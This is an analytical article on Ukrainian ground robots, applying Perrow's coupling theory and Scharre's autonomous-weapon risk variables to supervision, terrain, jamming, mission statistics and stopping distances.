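# Ground robots in Ukraine: how terrain, slow tempo and jamming affect coupling and human supervision

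## What would make a ground robot loosely or tightly coupled?

A ground robot, or uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), is a machine on wheels, tracks or legs that carries no driver. A person steers it from a distance, or it steers itself for part of the way. Armies have tried such machines for more than 80 years. In the Winter War of 1939–1940 the Soviet army used teletanks, small tanks with a machine gun that a crew in another tank steered by radio. From 1942 the German army used the Goliath, a tracked carrier steered by cable, to take 60 kilograms of explosive towards a target. The Goliath was slow, poorly protected and could not be steered without its cable, and few people thought it a success. In the present war Russia and Ukraine use thousands of ground robots to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay mines and attack.

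These robots fail often, and the consequences depend a good deal on how much time people have to respond. This idea is central to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. He calls a system tightly coupled if a failure in one part quickly and directly affects the others, and loosely coupled if spare time, stock, people or other methods can absorb the failure. Ground robots in Ukraine move slowly over rough ground, often near their operators and under enemy jamming. These conditions may keep the robots loosely coupled, but they may also give armies a reason to let them run with nobody watching.

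### Ways of controlling a ground robot

In teleoperation, a person sees through the robot's cameras and steers it continuously. The video and commands travel over a radio, satellite, mobile-phone or cable link. In supervised operation, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it in time. In unsupervised operation, nobody can watch or stop it, either by design or because the link has been lost.

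*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) makes much the same distinctions. Paul Scharre, then a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also describes a "semi-autonomous" mode, in which the machine does one task and then waits for a person to approve the next. For example, a weapon might find a target but hold its fire until a soldier agrees. His everyday example of a fully autonomous system is a household thermostat while the owner is out. If the owner can check and reset the thermostat from a phone, it is a supervised system.

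As the thermostat shows, the control mode has little to do with how sophisticated the machine is. A crude robot that rolls straight on after its link fails is operating unsupervised. One robot can also be in two modes at once, following a track by itself under supervision while a soldier aims its gun by hand. The mode can change in a moment if the link fails, depending on the robot's lost-link behaviour, meaning what its makers or crew have set it to do when that happens. A teleoperated robot becomes a parked vehicle if it is set to stop, or an unsupervised one if it is set to continue.

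### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow developed his theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania and published it in the 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. His later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run can be perfect. Equipment, procedures, operators and surroundings all fail now and then, and safeguards deal with most of these failures. The danger arises when two or more failures, perhaps small ones, combine in a way that no designer or training course anticipated.

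How likely such combinations are depends on what Perrow calls interactive complexity. Its signs include parts packed close together, subsystems that feed back into one another, controls that interact, and operators who have only indirect information about the system. Another sign is the common-mode connection, through which a single cause can disable several seemingly independent parts. The opposite of a complex system is a linear one, such as an assembly line, where a breakdown halfway along does not interact in surprising ways with a breakdown near the end. A teleoperated ground robot shows at least some of these signs of complexity. Its operator sees the ground only through a camera, and if steering, video and weapon all use one radio, a single failure can disable all three.

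Coupling determines what happens after failures combine. Perrow also lists signs of it, and they translate fairly easily into questions about a ground robot.

| If coupling is tight | If coupling is loose | What to ask about a ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | Delays are possible | Can it stop where it is without losing its load, or the wounded soldier it carries? |
| The sequence is fixed | The order can change | Can the crew choose another route, or go tomorrow? |
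| Only one method reaches the goal | Other methods exist | Could a flying drone, a truck or soldiers on foot do the job? |
| There is little slack in supplies, equipment or people | There is slack | Does the unit have a second robot, a charged battery and a rested operator? |
| Buffers and substitutes exist only where designers put them | Buffers and substitutes also turn up by luck | Can soldiers improvise a tow or a repair with what they have? |

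Of these signs, AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US government patient safety site's summary of Perrow's book, most emphasises the one about waiting. It defines a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain period once it has begun. It describes many health care organisations as complex, but only hospitals as both complex and tightly coupled.

Coupling and complexity vary independently. Perrow's example of a tightly coupled but linear system is a dam. Engineers can understand its failure and still be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher, reorder its courses and reverse a bad decision. Coupling can also change over time. In Perrow's account, air traffic control became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow lanes for aircraft became technically feasible.

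Three Mile Island had both properties. Moisture from a leaking seal shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. A valve in the emergency cooling system had been left closed, a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it, and a relief valve opened and then stuck. As Scharre retells it, all of this happened within 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the relief valve stuck open. Over half the core melted. Perrow stresses that three of the four failures had happened before and that the staff could easily have handled any of them on its own.

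Perrow reserves the term "normal accident" for this kind of event. In a later essay, *Normal Accidents* in The Montreal Review, he applies it only when everyone was trying hard to be safe, complexity produced the unexpected interaction, and tight coupling produced the cascade. He therefore excludes the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he considers preventable. Scharre includes Fukushima because one earthquake and the tsunami that followed took out both the grid power and nearly all the backup generators. A ground robot that hits a mine or runs out of battery has suffered an ordinary failure, which can be explained without Perrow's theory. Jamming, like the Fukushima tsunami, is an outside event that can disable several protections at once, so Scharre's broader usage fits it better.

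Perrow also distinguishes incidents, which damage only a part or a small assembly of parts, from accidents, which disrupt the whole system. The distinction therefore depends on how the system is defined. A burnt-out robot is a total loss if the system is the robot itself, but only one damaged component if the system is a brigade's supply line, which may carry on without it.

### Where military operations fall on the chart

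Perrow plotted some two dozen kinds of organisation and technology on a chart, with interaction running from linear to complex and coupling from loose to tight. Three of the entries are military. Two of them, early warning systems and the handling of nuclear weapons, are complex and tightly coupled, like nuclear plants and aircraft, according to *Theorizing about organizations* (2019). The third is labelled "military adventures". *The Failed Thermostat* (2018), a Strategy Bridge article on military command, reports that Perrow classes military operational environments as complex but loosely coupled.

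That placement describes campaigns, not equipment, so it doesn't show that ground robots are loosely coupled. In his encyclopedia article, Perrow lists "weapon systems" among the things that are both complex and tightly coupled. An armed ground robot is a weapon system used in a military operation, so both descriptions apply, and the chart alone doesn't show which matters more.

The chart also rests on judgement. In *Organizational Systems Theory and Command and Control Concepts* (2013), a student paper at the US Army War College, Colonel Hugh Shoults drew up a military version. He put raids in the tight and linear quadrant, counterinsurgency in the loose and complex one, and nuclear war in the tight and complex one. He conceded that people could argue about the exact positions indefinitely. He also used the assembly line as an example of tight coupling, although Perrow's own scheme treats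 assembly-line factories as loosely coupled. Since careful readers can disagree about a factory, calling ground robots loosely coupled tells readers little without specifying which delays, substitutes and spare people exist.

Shoults observes that how coupled and complex an operation looks depends on the level of command. A counterinsurgency campaign looks tightly coupled and complex to the national leadership, loosely coupled and complex to the generals running it, and loosely coupled and fairly linear to the companies in the villages. He describes ground convoys as tightly coupled, even within larger operations that are not. Ground robots often do the work of convoys, but a robot travelling alone doesn't block a column behind it if it stops.

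Perrow argued that tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast and only people at the top see the whole system, while complex systems need decentralised control, because only people close to the machinery can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled need both kinds of control at once, and he saw no clear way to provide them. Complex but loosely coupled systems avoid this conflict, and The Strategy Bridge reports that Perrow recommends decentralised control for them. For a ground robot, this would mean that the nearest crew can deal with problems without waiting for anyone higher up.

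### Scharre's adaptation to weapons

Perrow studied whether failures spread. In 2016, Scharre used the theory to ask how much harm a malfunctioning weapon could do before somebody corrected it. He wrote at the time that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", and several of his cases are hypothetical. His variables are still useful because they can be applied to one machine at a time.

He begins with inherent hazard, the harm that could result if the machine did its task wrongly. This depends on the task and on the surroundings: a self-driving car is more hazardous among pedestrians than on a closed track. Next comes the delay between the start of a failure and the corrective action. Signals take time to travel, and a person needs time to notice that something is wrong and to work out what to do. Correction succeeds only if

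time to notice + time to decide + time for the command to arrive and take effect < time until the harm is done.

The right-hand side is the time for correction. Hazard and delay together give the damage potential, which is the harm the machine could do before a person stops it or it stops by itself. For weapons, Scharre adds the speed of engagements, the amount of ammunition and geographic reach. A bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has a far higher damage potential than a small quadcopter with a pistol, even if both choose their own targets.

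A fault is more dangerous in a weapon with greater reach and endurance, as a comparison of two existing weapons shows. The HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that somebody has already picked. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can circle for more than two and a half hours, searching a wide area for radars. Suppose both carried the same seeker, and it misidentified friendly radars as hostile. Each weapon could destroy only one thing. But the HARM would be limited to what lay in its narrow field of view during a short flight, while the Harpy would have hours to find a wrong target, and its operators might be unable to call it back.

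Damage potential and coupling therefore overlap but are not the same. If a supply robot tips into a ditch half a second after a steering error, its operator has no time to intervene, but the accident may damage only the cargo. A robot carrying a large explosive charge could creep in the wrong direction for ten minutes and kill a squad if nobody corrected it, even though the operator had plenty of time to do so.

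Scharre's last variable is the total damage that all the identical systems in use at one time could do. A software flaw in one machine is probably present in every copy. Soldiers also make fatal mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. When many systems are in use, even rare failures should be expected. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US-led coalition deployed 60 Patriot air defence batteries while its aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The batteries fired in 11 engagements, and two of these brought down friendly aircraft.

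### Coupling is not independence, and it is not supervision

Some military writers use "coupling" to mean how closely a machine works with people. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, quotes a 2015 Pentagon assessment that ranks autonomous systems this way, from "tightly coupled to loosely coupled". A machine that alerts a soldier to a threat is tightly coupled, while a strike aircraft that carries on by itself after the enemy has cut its communications is loosely coupled. This is almost the reverse of what worried Perrow. The Pentagon would call a robot loosely coupled if it drove on through jamming with nobody in contact, but the main concern for accidents is that the robot has lost the person most likely to catch its errors.

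The two usages overlap in one case. A teleoperated robot needs its link continuously, so losing the link immediately interrupts the driving. Letting the robot steer itself loosens that connection in both Perrow's sense and the Pentagon's. But it may also reduce slack elsewhere by removing the operator's ability to compensate for other failures, such as a blocked track or a wrong map.

A loosely coupled robot has time and slack, but supervision also requires somebody in a position to use them. In Scharre's example of self-driving cars, a steering wheel gives an inattentive driver only "the illusion of control" at highway speed in dense traffic, but it is a real safeguard for an attentive driver at low speed. A third case, which matters a great deal in Ukraine, is a slow robot that leaves time to intervene but that nobody can reach.

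A supervisor who has time to intervene may still fail to prevent a mistake. In the first of the Patriot shootings, the system mistook a British Tornado for an incoming missile, and the soldier who had to approve the shot did so. Perrow cites Scott Snook's study of two American fighters that shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials over northern Iraq. The weather was clear, the helicopters were on an announced flight plan, and the fighters called them by radio and flew past to look at them before firing. The pilots had some time to correct their mistake, but they misread what they saw. A person watching a ground robot through a poor camera could also misread what they see.

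### What might loosen coupling, and at what level

Low speed and rough ground could both loosen coupling. A slow robot covers little distance while its operator works out what has gone wrong, and one that bogs down usually stops by itself. But stopping loosens coupling only if the robot can safely stay where it is. Pilots hunt vehicles near the front with FPV drones, small attack drones flown through an onboard camera, and a stationary robot is an easy target. If it is carrying a wounded soldier, the delay itself may harm the soldier.

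Short distances and nearby operators should also help, since people close by can go out to a stranded robot, tow it back or send another, provided they can move. With many drones overhead, an operator in a cellar two kilometres away may be unable to reach the robot.

The least obvious claim is that jamming might loosen coupling by making it risky to rely on any one network. Crews that expect to lose the radio link have good reason to keep cables, other radios and other means of transport in reserve, and a robot set to stop when it loses the signal cannot carry an error very far. But jamming also cuts robots off from their supervisors, can do so to many robots at once, and gives commanders a reason to buy machines that keep operating unsupervised.

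Driving, firing and the fleet as a whole can differ in how tightly they are coupled. In driving, the time for correction runs from a wrong turn or a lost link to a crash, a capture or a drone strike, and low speed can lengthen it. Low speed does not help with firing, because nobody can correct a round once it is fired, so any slack with armed robots has to come before the trigger is pulled.

At the level of the fleet, coupling depends on whether trouble with one robot spreads to others. Perrow became somewhat more optimistic about large systems after 1 January 2000, when many computers failed over the date change but the failures stayed isolated. He concluded that single systems may be tightly coupled inside but only loosely coupled to each other. A fleet of separate robots with separate crews seems to fit that description, unless the robots share software, a satellite service or a radio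 band. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding objects that accident theory pays too little attention to how armed forces buy and develop their software. Kramer (2016), who applied Perrow's theory to a military taskforce, warns of "hidden" interconnections between units that seem to act independently. For ground robots, such a connection could be a single workshop that repairs the machines of several battalions.

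## What do ground robots do in this war, and how many are there?

Ground robots in Ukraine mostly carry supplies. They also bring back the wounded and the dead. Less often, they lay or clear mines, fire on enemy positions, or drive up to a target and explode. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes the support tasks as easier for robots than infantry combat, because weak communication links and difficult navigation matter less in support work.

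Ukraine turned to ground robots because flying drones had made the last kilometres to the front deadly for people. Ordinary vehicles used to deliver supplies, rotate troops and collect casualties in a belt along the front, but Russian FPV drones have in effect barred them from this "kill zone", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The belt is 20 kilometres deep in places, according to NATO documents cited in Glavcom's *Чи врятує робот пораненого?* (2026), and a strike can follow within minutes of a drone spotting a target.

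Armour gives only limited protection. In Radio Svoboda's *Дрони рятують життя солдатів. Історії евакуації поранених з допомогою НРК* (2026), an ambulance crew member from the 128th Heavy Mechanised Brigade recalled three attempts to fetch two wounded soldiers. On the first, the vehicle damaged a wheel and turned back. On the second, it ran over three anti-personnel mines, lost three wheels and barely got out. The third succeeded because a neighbouring unit's robot carried the men about three kilometres to the ambulance.

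Carrying supplies on foot exposes more people and moves less cargo. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* describes brigade robots that can deliver up to 450 pounds (about 200 kilograms) per trip. If each soldier could carry 25 kilograms on top of a weapon and armour, eight would have to walk the same route to deliver that load. When a robot burns on the way, the army loses a machine and its cargo. Yanenko (2026), in the opinion column *Меньше погибших в килзоне*, calls the robots "risk absorbers" for this reason. Replacing a truck with a robot may not make failures less frequent, but it makes most of them much less harmful.

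### A supply run

The 128th Brigade's robot squad loads its machines with fuel, ammunition, batteries, Vampire bomber drones and parcels of food. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026) puts the usual load at 200 to 300 kilograms. When crews can wait for a favourable moment, they drive mostly at night or at dawn, according to Glavcom's *Яку частку медичних евакуацій на фронті забезпечують роботи?* (2026). The operator stays under cover. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, citing the Associated Press, describes a soldier who directs such missions from a basement near Kostiantynivka, less than ten kilometres from the front.

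In the 128th Brigade, the robot carries parcels only as far as the positions of drone crews, who unload them and fly them on to infantry dugouts at the very front. The robot then drives back, sometimes with a wounded soldier on board. The unit reports the run in DELTA, the armed forces' digital combat system, and specialists at Brave1, a state-backed defence technology cluster, verify it.

Most of this cargo can wait. The squad's commander told Radio Svoboda that his crews can make four runs in a night and average about two. They had made about 40 runs in the past month, or roughly 20 nights' work at that average, so in principle they could repeat a failed run on another night. But on some of the idle nights, the sky may have been too dangerous for anyone to drive.

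### An evacuation

An evacuation is more urgent than a supply run and takes more people. Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation* reports how Maksym Shtrul, a company commander in the 1st Separate Medical Battalion, divides the work. One specialist prepares the mission and plans the route. A medic keeps in contact with the wounded soldier and helps him prepare for loading. The operators drive the robot and watch the link, and they can temporarily move the robot into cover if they expect connection problems. Engineers stand by to help with breakdowns and obstacles.

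When the robot arrives, the wounded soldier has to climb on or have a comrade lift him. The 128th Brigade's squad commander told Radio Svoboda that frightened soldiers have often snapped off antennas and other parts while doing this. His squad now teaches recruits how to load a robot.

Operators also adapt their driving to the patient's condition. Those in the Khartiia Brigade told 24 Kanal, for *Россияне постоянно ведут охоту, устраивают засады* (2026), that they ask about it before setting out because a badly injured person needs a slower ride. They stay in touch through a flying drone and know a place along the route where the robot can pull in if something goes wrong. They recently brought a 61-year-old civilian with a suspected stroke out of the Lyptsi area in an hour, though such trips can take much longer.

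The robot goes only as far as a meeting point, where an armoured ambulance should take over. The robot's trip was three kilometres in the 128th Brigade's case, while *Khartiia Brigade successfully evacuates wounded soldier thanks to ground robot* (Hubina, 2025) describes one of 12 kilometres in May 2025. Medics can ventilate a patient, give blood or move a tourniquet in the ambulance, but not on the robot. A coordinator from the Hospitallers, a volunteer medical battalion, told Glavcom that a soldier with a tourniquet high on the groin could lose the leg after hours on a robot.

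Serhii Tolkachov, deputy commander of the Medical Forces, said in Glavcom's *Евакуація поранених* (2026) that for this reason the forces still prefer crewed armoured ambulances where the risk is acceptable. He also thinks a robot's mission should not be judged by speed alone, since a long safe route may be better than a short dangerous one.

A spare robot may be of little help in an emergency, as a case from August 2026 shows. LB.ua's *Вивезти пораненого з кілзони* (2026) describes two wounded soldiers strapped to a robot in the middle of a road, with open fields around them, the sun rising and a Russian drone already hunting the robot. Vladyslav Polskyi, a company commander nearby, knew that another robot could set out but would take a long time to cross the bad ground. He drove out himself in a pickup without a jammer, wearing no body armour, and brought both men back. The president made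 him a Hero of Ukraine. Polskyi's pickup was a substitute found by luck, which in Perrow's terms is a sign of loose coupling. But the second robot gave no usable slack, because the men could not wait for it, and the rescue exposed a soldier to the danger that robots are supposed to spare people.

Ihor Lutsenko, a serviceman and former member of parliament, argues in *Государство обрекает украинского солдата в килл-зоне на медленную смерть в случае ранения* that today's robots are usually fit only for carrying the dead and that units put the wounded on them out of despair. He writes that many robots never reach the casualty, and he wants well-armoured vehicles, crewed or remotely driven, instead. His piece is a polemic and gives no failure rate. Some units have had better results. In the autumn of 2025, a company of the 110th Mechanised Brigade evacuated eight wounded in one night with a single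 robot, four at a time. Its commander told Radio Svoboda that thick fog had helped.

### How many missions, and by how many units

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence publishes a monthly count of logistics and evacuation missions. The table takes these counts from Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026). The numbers of units come from the ministry's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026) and the news site Censor.NET's *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026). The last column divides missions by units.

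| Month | Missions | Units using robots | Missions per unit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | over 2,900 | 67 | 1.4 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 | 117 | 2.1 |
| February | 7,960 | | |
| March | 9,072 | 167 | 1.8 |
| April | 11,028 | | |
| May | 14,059 | 230 | 2.0 |
| June | 16,663 | | |
| July | 19,935 | | |
| August | 25,136 | | |
| September | 28,491 | | |
| October | 31,398 | | |

Ground robots carried out about 171,000 missions in the first ten months of 2026, including about 1,000 a day in October. The number of missions nearly doubled between January and May, but the average stayed at around two per unit per day, so the growth came from more units using robots. The 128th Brigade also averages two missions a night. If there had still been 230 units in October, each would have carried out about 4.4 missions a day, but the number of units has probably risen, since the Kyiv Independent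 reports robot companies and battalions in almost every brigade. At two missions a day, a crew has hours between them to charge batteries, repair damage or choose another route.

These figures need some caution because they come from a ministry that wants to show progress. Units also earn points for each mission that Brave1 verifies, which they can spend on drones, robots and jammers at an online market called Brave1 Market. The points give units a reason to log every trip, and perhaps to split one load across two trips. Some of the early growth may also reflect better record-keeping, because DELTA expanded its reporting of robot missions during the period.

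The ministry also categorizes missions inconsistently. In its report on March, it called that month's roughly 9,000 missions "combat and logistical", while its later series lists them under logistics and evacuation. More importantly for a study of accidents, the Kyiv Independent describes the log as a record of successful missions. A robot destroyed on the way out may not appear in it, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the series.

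### How many robots, at what price, and how many are lost?

Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to the Modern War Institute. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) reports that the state had contracted more than 22,000 for the year by 20 August 2026, almost twice the total for all of 2025. The defence minister had planned to contract 25,000 by the end of June, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine's robot army has already completed 50,000 battlefield missions this year* (2026). The ministry's comparison implies that the state contracted only 11,000 or 12,000 robots in 2025, fewer than the 15,000 delivered, so the two counts must cover different purchases. Neither count shows how many robots are in working order at the front.

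Dozens of firms make hundreds of variants, so prices vary. They range from about $1,000 to $64,000, according to an Associated Press report relayed by UNIAN. Yanenko, citing the news outlet The New Voice of Ukraine, writes that ordinary models start at $5,000 to $6,000 and reach $20,000 with batteries, digital radio and a terminal for Starlink, the satellite internet service. Judging by one large set of orders, a typical price is around $10,000. Units received 1,028 robots worth 487.2 million hryvnias through a state marketplace, or about 474,000 hryvnias each.

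Reports of losses vary widely. In the Small Wars Journal (2025), a company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade counted two robots lost in 60 missions, one to an FPV drone and one to operator error. A platoon commander told UNIAN that three or four were destroyed in some weeks. Colonel Ihor Plis of the Medical Forces told Glavcom that one unit lost five in a row during a single mission, and Shtrul recalled about 15 FPV drones attacking one robot. If every unit lost one robot in 30 missions, like the 92nd Brigade's company, about 1,050 robots worth roughly $10 million would have been lost in October. The army could replace that many from the contracts it has signed, but a unit that loses four in a week may run out long before the army does.

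Crews cause some of these losses themselves. An observer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* had seen operators use the same supply route for half a year, which made their robots easy targets. The financial director of a robot maker added that drone pilots train on simulators, but ground-robot operators have no simulators to train on.

### Do robots carry only 0.3% of the wounded?

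Plis, who heads the department that coordinates military medicine in the Medical Forces Command, told Glavcom in September 2026 that robots account for 0.25 to 0.3% of all medical evacuations. People still bring out most of the wounded on foot or in armoured vehicles, cars, quad bikes and motorcycles. A soldier may wait several days for a robot, because crews often collect the wounded on the way back from a supply run.

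His percentage is hard to reconcile with another official count. An officer of the 7th Corps of the Air Assault Forces said in Ukrinform's *У 7-му корпусі ДШВ за рік виконали понад 8 тисяч місій* (2026) that the corps's units had completed more than 8,000 robot missions in 2026, over 600 of them evacuations. If 600 evacuations were 0.3% of all medical evacuations, Ukraine would have carried out at least 200,000 in about ten months, and more if other corps also evacuated casualties by robot.

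The two officers may be counting different things. Plis's total could include the sick and every later transfer between hospitals, while the corps may count trips that brought back the dead. The National Guard does include the dead among the 499 soldiers whom its flying drones and ground robots have evacuated, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія за допомогою дронів і НРК доставила 6,2 тисячі тонн вантажів* (2026). So the 0.3%, though an official estimate, is a poor guide to how often a robot rescues someone from the most dangerous stretch. By both officers' figures, evacuation is still a minor task for robots, accounting for about one robot mission in 13 in the 7th Corps.

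### The Russian fleet

Much of the public evidence about Russia's ground robots comes from the Ukrainians who attack them. One Russian model, the Kurier ("courier"), appears in the photograph accompanying *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026). Ukraine's defence ministry links the Russian robots to supply and to the preparation of assaults (LB.ua, *Сили оборони уразили понад 4000 ворожих НРК від початку року*, 2026).

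The ministry claims that Ukrainian drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between 1 January and 23 November 2026. The monthly breakdown in Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026) falls from 460 in January to 215 in March, then rises to 511 in August, about 16 a day. It does not show whether Russia used fewer robots in March or Ukrainian pilots found fewer.

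Video recordings support the claim, but Brave1 verifies the recordings too, and Ukrainian units earn points for drone strikes as well as for robot missions. Vivdych notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's tally was only 3,213 on the same date, although that count began in 2022. The ministry includes disabled robots, and it may count a machine twice if two units hit it, which could explain part of the gap. Even the lower number implies that Russia has fielded thousands.

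According to the ministry, these losses force Russia to move supplies with scarce armoured vehicles or with soldiers on foot. If so, Russian units can still deliver supplies when robots fail, but doing so puts more soldiers at risk.

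## How much time do slow speed and rough ground leave to correct a mistake?

Ground robots in Ukraine travel at about 10 km/h, a jogging pace. At that speed, they need up to two hours to cross a danger zone 20 kilometres wide, according to Pultarova's *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots*. Dignitas Fund, a Ukrainian charity, lists similar top speeds for two supply robots, 9 km/h for the HNOM-LM and 12 km/h for the larger Murakha.

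Whole journeys often take longer than these speeds suggest. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites a soldier whose unit sent one Termit, a small tracked robot, on 18 sorties in a month. The robot spent 88.5 hours on the move, or about 4.9 hours per sortie. If each round trip was 20 kilometres, its average speed was about 4 km/h.

### What slows, tips or traps a robot

Much of the delay comes from the terrain. A Ukrainian commander told Euromaidan Press that after rain, heavy black soil clogs a robot's running gear and can strand it, and that even short distances can take hours. Maksym Shtrul, the medical company commander, told Army FM that bombing changes a route after the crew has planned it. Euromaidan Press reports that a glide bomb can leave a crater about five metres deep in the road, and that a fallen tree can block a route with no way around it. A company commander in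 the 92nd Assault Brigade told the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that loose power lines in abandoned villages tangle in the robots' tracks.

Friendly tanks and armoured carriers can also trap a small robot, because they leave deep ruts in soft soil, especially in spring and autumn. Oleksandr Kostur, an engineer who analysed the problem for 24 Kanal, therefore wants every robot to climb a 30-degree slope, drive across a 20-degree slope and get over a step 350 millimetres high. He also wants at least 200 millimetres of ground clearance. The Murakha has 240, but the HNOM-LM has only 160.

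Many Ukrainian robots have wheels fixed rigidly to the frame, which makes them easy to build and repair. But on uneven ground, only some of the wheels may touch the surface, and the robot can then veer off course, hit something or tip over. Kostur adds that calculations for a stationary machine can mislead designers, because a moving robot's body rocks and its tyres sink. He estimates that a stuck or overturned robot has about a 70% chance of being effectively lost, but gives no count of cases to support this.

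A driver on board would feel the vehicle lean and hear the wheels spin, but a remote operator has to work this out from video. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on steering robots over rough ground, warns that operators may misjudge what the robot can cross because their information is incomplete and late. Jorge Rivero, a former US Marine bomb-disposal technician, writes in his article for the Modern War Institute that he once spent nearly forty minutes inching a robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan in 2013. None of its four cameras showed what the tracks were about to hit, so he stopped every few metres to switch between them.

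Mud can also cover the camera lens, and few robots carry passengers who can wipe it off. On one winter evacuation, three wounded soldiers from the Khartiia Corps's sector helped the operators by wiping mud and ice off the camera and watching the sky for drones, according to The Insider's *Robots in arms*.

### How far does a robot go before its operator can stop it?

Remote drivers slow down when the link is slow. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten volunteers used a joystick to steer a simulated robot whose response lagged by up to half a second. They drove more slowly as the lag grew, and both their speed and accuracy became significantly worse between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Drivers therefore go slowly partly as a precaution, to regain some of the time they lose to the delay.

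A driver that tries to hold its speed can lose control after a small increase in video delay. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) ran 180 simulated drives in which software steered a car by delayed video at a target speed of 30 km/h. The car finished every route when the delay was 150 milliseconds, but fewer than half when it was 225 milliseconds, a delay in which the car moved less than two metres. At the longer delay, the car swung from side to side because the software was responding to an outdated picture.

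Delays of this size occur even on good networks. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) remotely drove a real car over a commercial phone network in Luxembourg. The picture reached the driver 0.2 seconds late on average, and the wheels sometimes took 0.75 seconds to follow the steering command. They considered the system safe only below 20 km/h, and their tests involved no mud or jamming.

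A simple calculation shows what this means for a ground robot. Suppose that the operator sees a ditch on the screen, that the link adds half a second in total, and that the operator takes one second to react. Suppose also that the robot brakes at 3 metres per second squared, a moderate rate for loose ground. Then

stopping distance = speed × 1.5 s + speed² ÷ (2 × 3 m/s²).

At 10 km/h, or 2.8 metres a second, the robot travels about 4 metres before it begins to brake and a little over 1 metre while braking. At 20 km/h, it travels about 8 metres before braking and about 5 metres while braking. Doubling the speed doubles the distance travelled before braking and quadruples the braking distance.

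The robot's safe speed depends on how far ahead the operator can see the ditch. If the operator sees it from 10 metres, a robot at 10 km/h stops with more than 4 metres to spare, while one at 20 km/h ends up in the ditch. The highest safe speed under these assumptions is about 16 km/h. If darkness or a dirty lens cuts the view to 5 metres, even 10 km/h is slightly too fast. A two-second video freeze at 10 km/h adds 5.6 metres to the stopping distance.

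Navigation errors leave much more time than this. At 10 km/h, an operator who notices a wrong turn after a minute has driven the robot about 170 metres and can usually turn it around. A buried mine leaves no time, because the operator may never see it. Low speed gives people more time to correct a mistake only if they can notice it before it causes harm.

### When is it safe to stop?

In most places, the crew of a ground robot can leave it standing without power while they study a map, wait for the video to return or ask a colleague for advice. An aircraft that loses power falls, because an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air and a quadcopter has to keep its rotors turning. A ground robot that loses power on level ground rolls a short distance and stops, though on a steep slope it may slide or tip. In Perrow's terms, delays are possible with a ground robot and the order of steps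 can change.

Engineers often treat stopping as the safe response to a fault. Khalil and Kwon set their software to brake if the camera pictures became too old. A Zmiy robot carrying a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk lost contact with its crew for an hour and a half under heavy fire, according to its manufacturer. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian robot survives artillery, mines and FPVs to save wounded soldier* (2025) reports that the crew then regained the connection and brought the man to the medics. A small aircraft could not have stayed in the air without guidance for that long and then continued its mission.

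A parked electric robot also uses little energy for movement, so waiting need not end the mission. ArmyInform's *One for three* (2025) describes a Termit from the 33rd Mechanised Brigade that brought back three wounded soldiers on a single charge in an operation of more than ten hours. But when the brigade's robots run out of charge or get stuck in mud, soldiers walk several kilometres under the threat of FPV drones to recover them, according to Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*.

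Stopping is more dangerous in some places than others. Shtrul says that Russian forces try to strike anything that moves, and that crews can hide a robot under trees or in vegetation more easily than a large vehicle. An operator who expects trouble can drive into cover and wait, but a robot that breaks down may stop in the middle of a field. In August 2026, a drone hit an evacuation robot and it stopped in the open, so Vladyslav Polskyi drove out in his pickup, according to Euromaidan Press' *A Russian drone knocked out an evacuation robot* (2026). Stopping prevented a crash but left two wounded men where Russian pilots could see them.

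Some units now send another robot to recover a stranded one. Engineers in the 92nd Assault Brigade welded a hook onto a Termit, and CEPA's reporter watched them use it to pull in a broken-down robot that weighed about 270 kilograms with its load, which took several attempts. The tow robot gives the unit slack to recover from a breakdown without exposing more people, but only if it can reach the stranded machine. UA.News' *Ukrainian troops evacuated a damaged ground robot using another ROV* describes another recovery, in which a soldier from the 91st Separate Anti-Tank Battalion drove a larger platform into the danger zone and loaded a damaged robot onto it. Jammers and interceptor drones covered him, and he returned safely.

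### An attack leaves only seconds

An FPV drone flying at 100 km/h covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. A robot at 10 km/h moves 50 metres in that time. If the link delay takes half a second and the operator takes a second to react, the robot can still move about 46 metres to reach cover. If the crew notices the drone only when it is 100 metres away, the drone arrives in less than four seconds, and the robot moves about 10 metres in that time.

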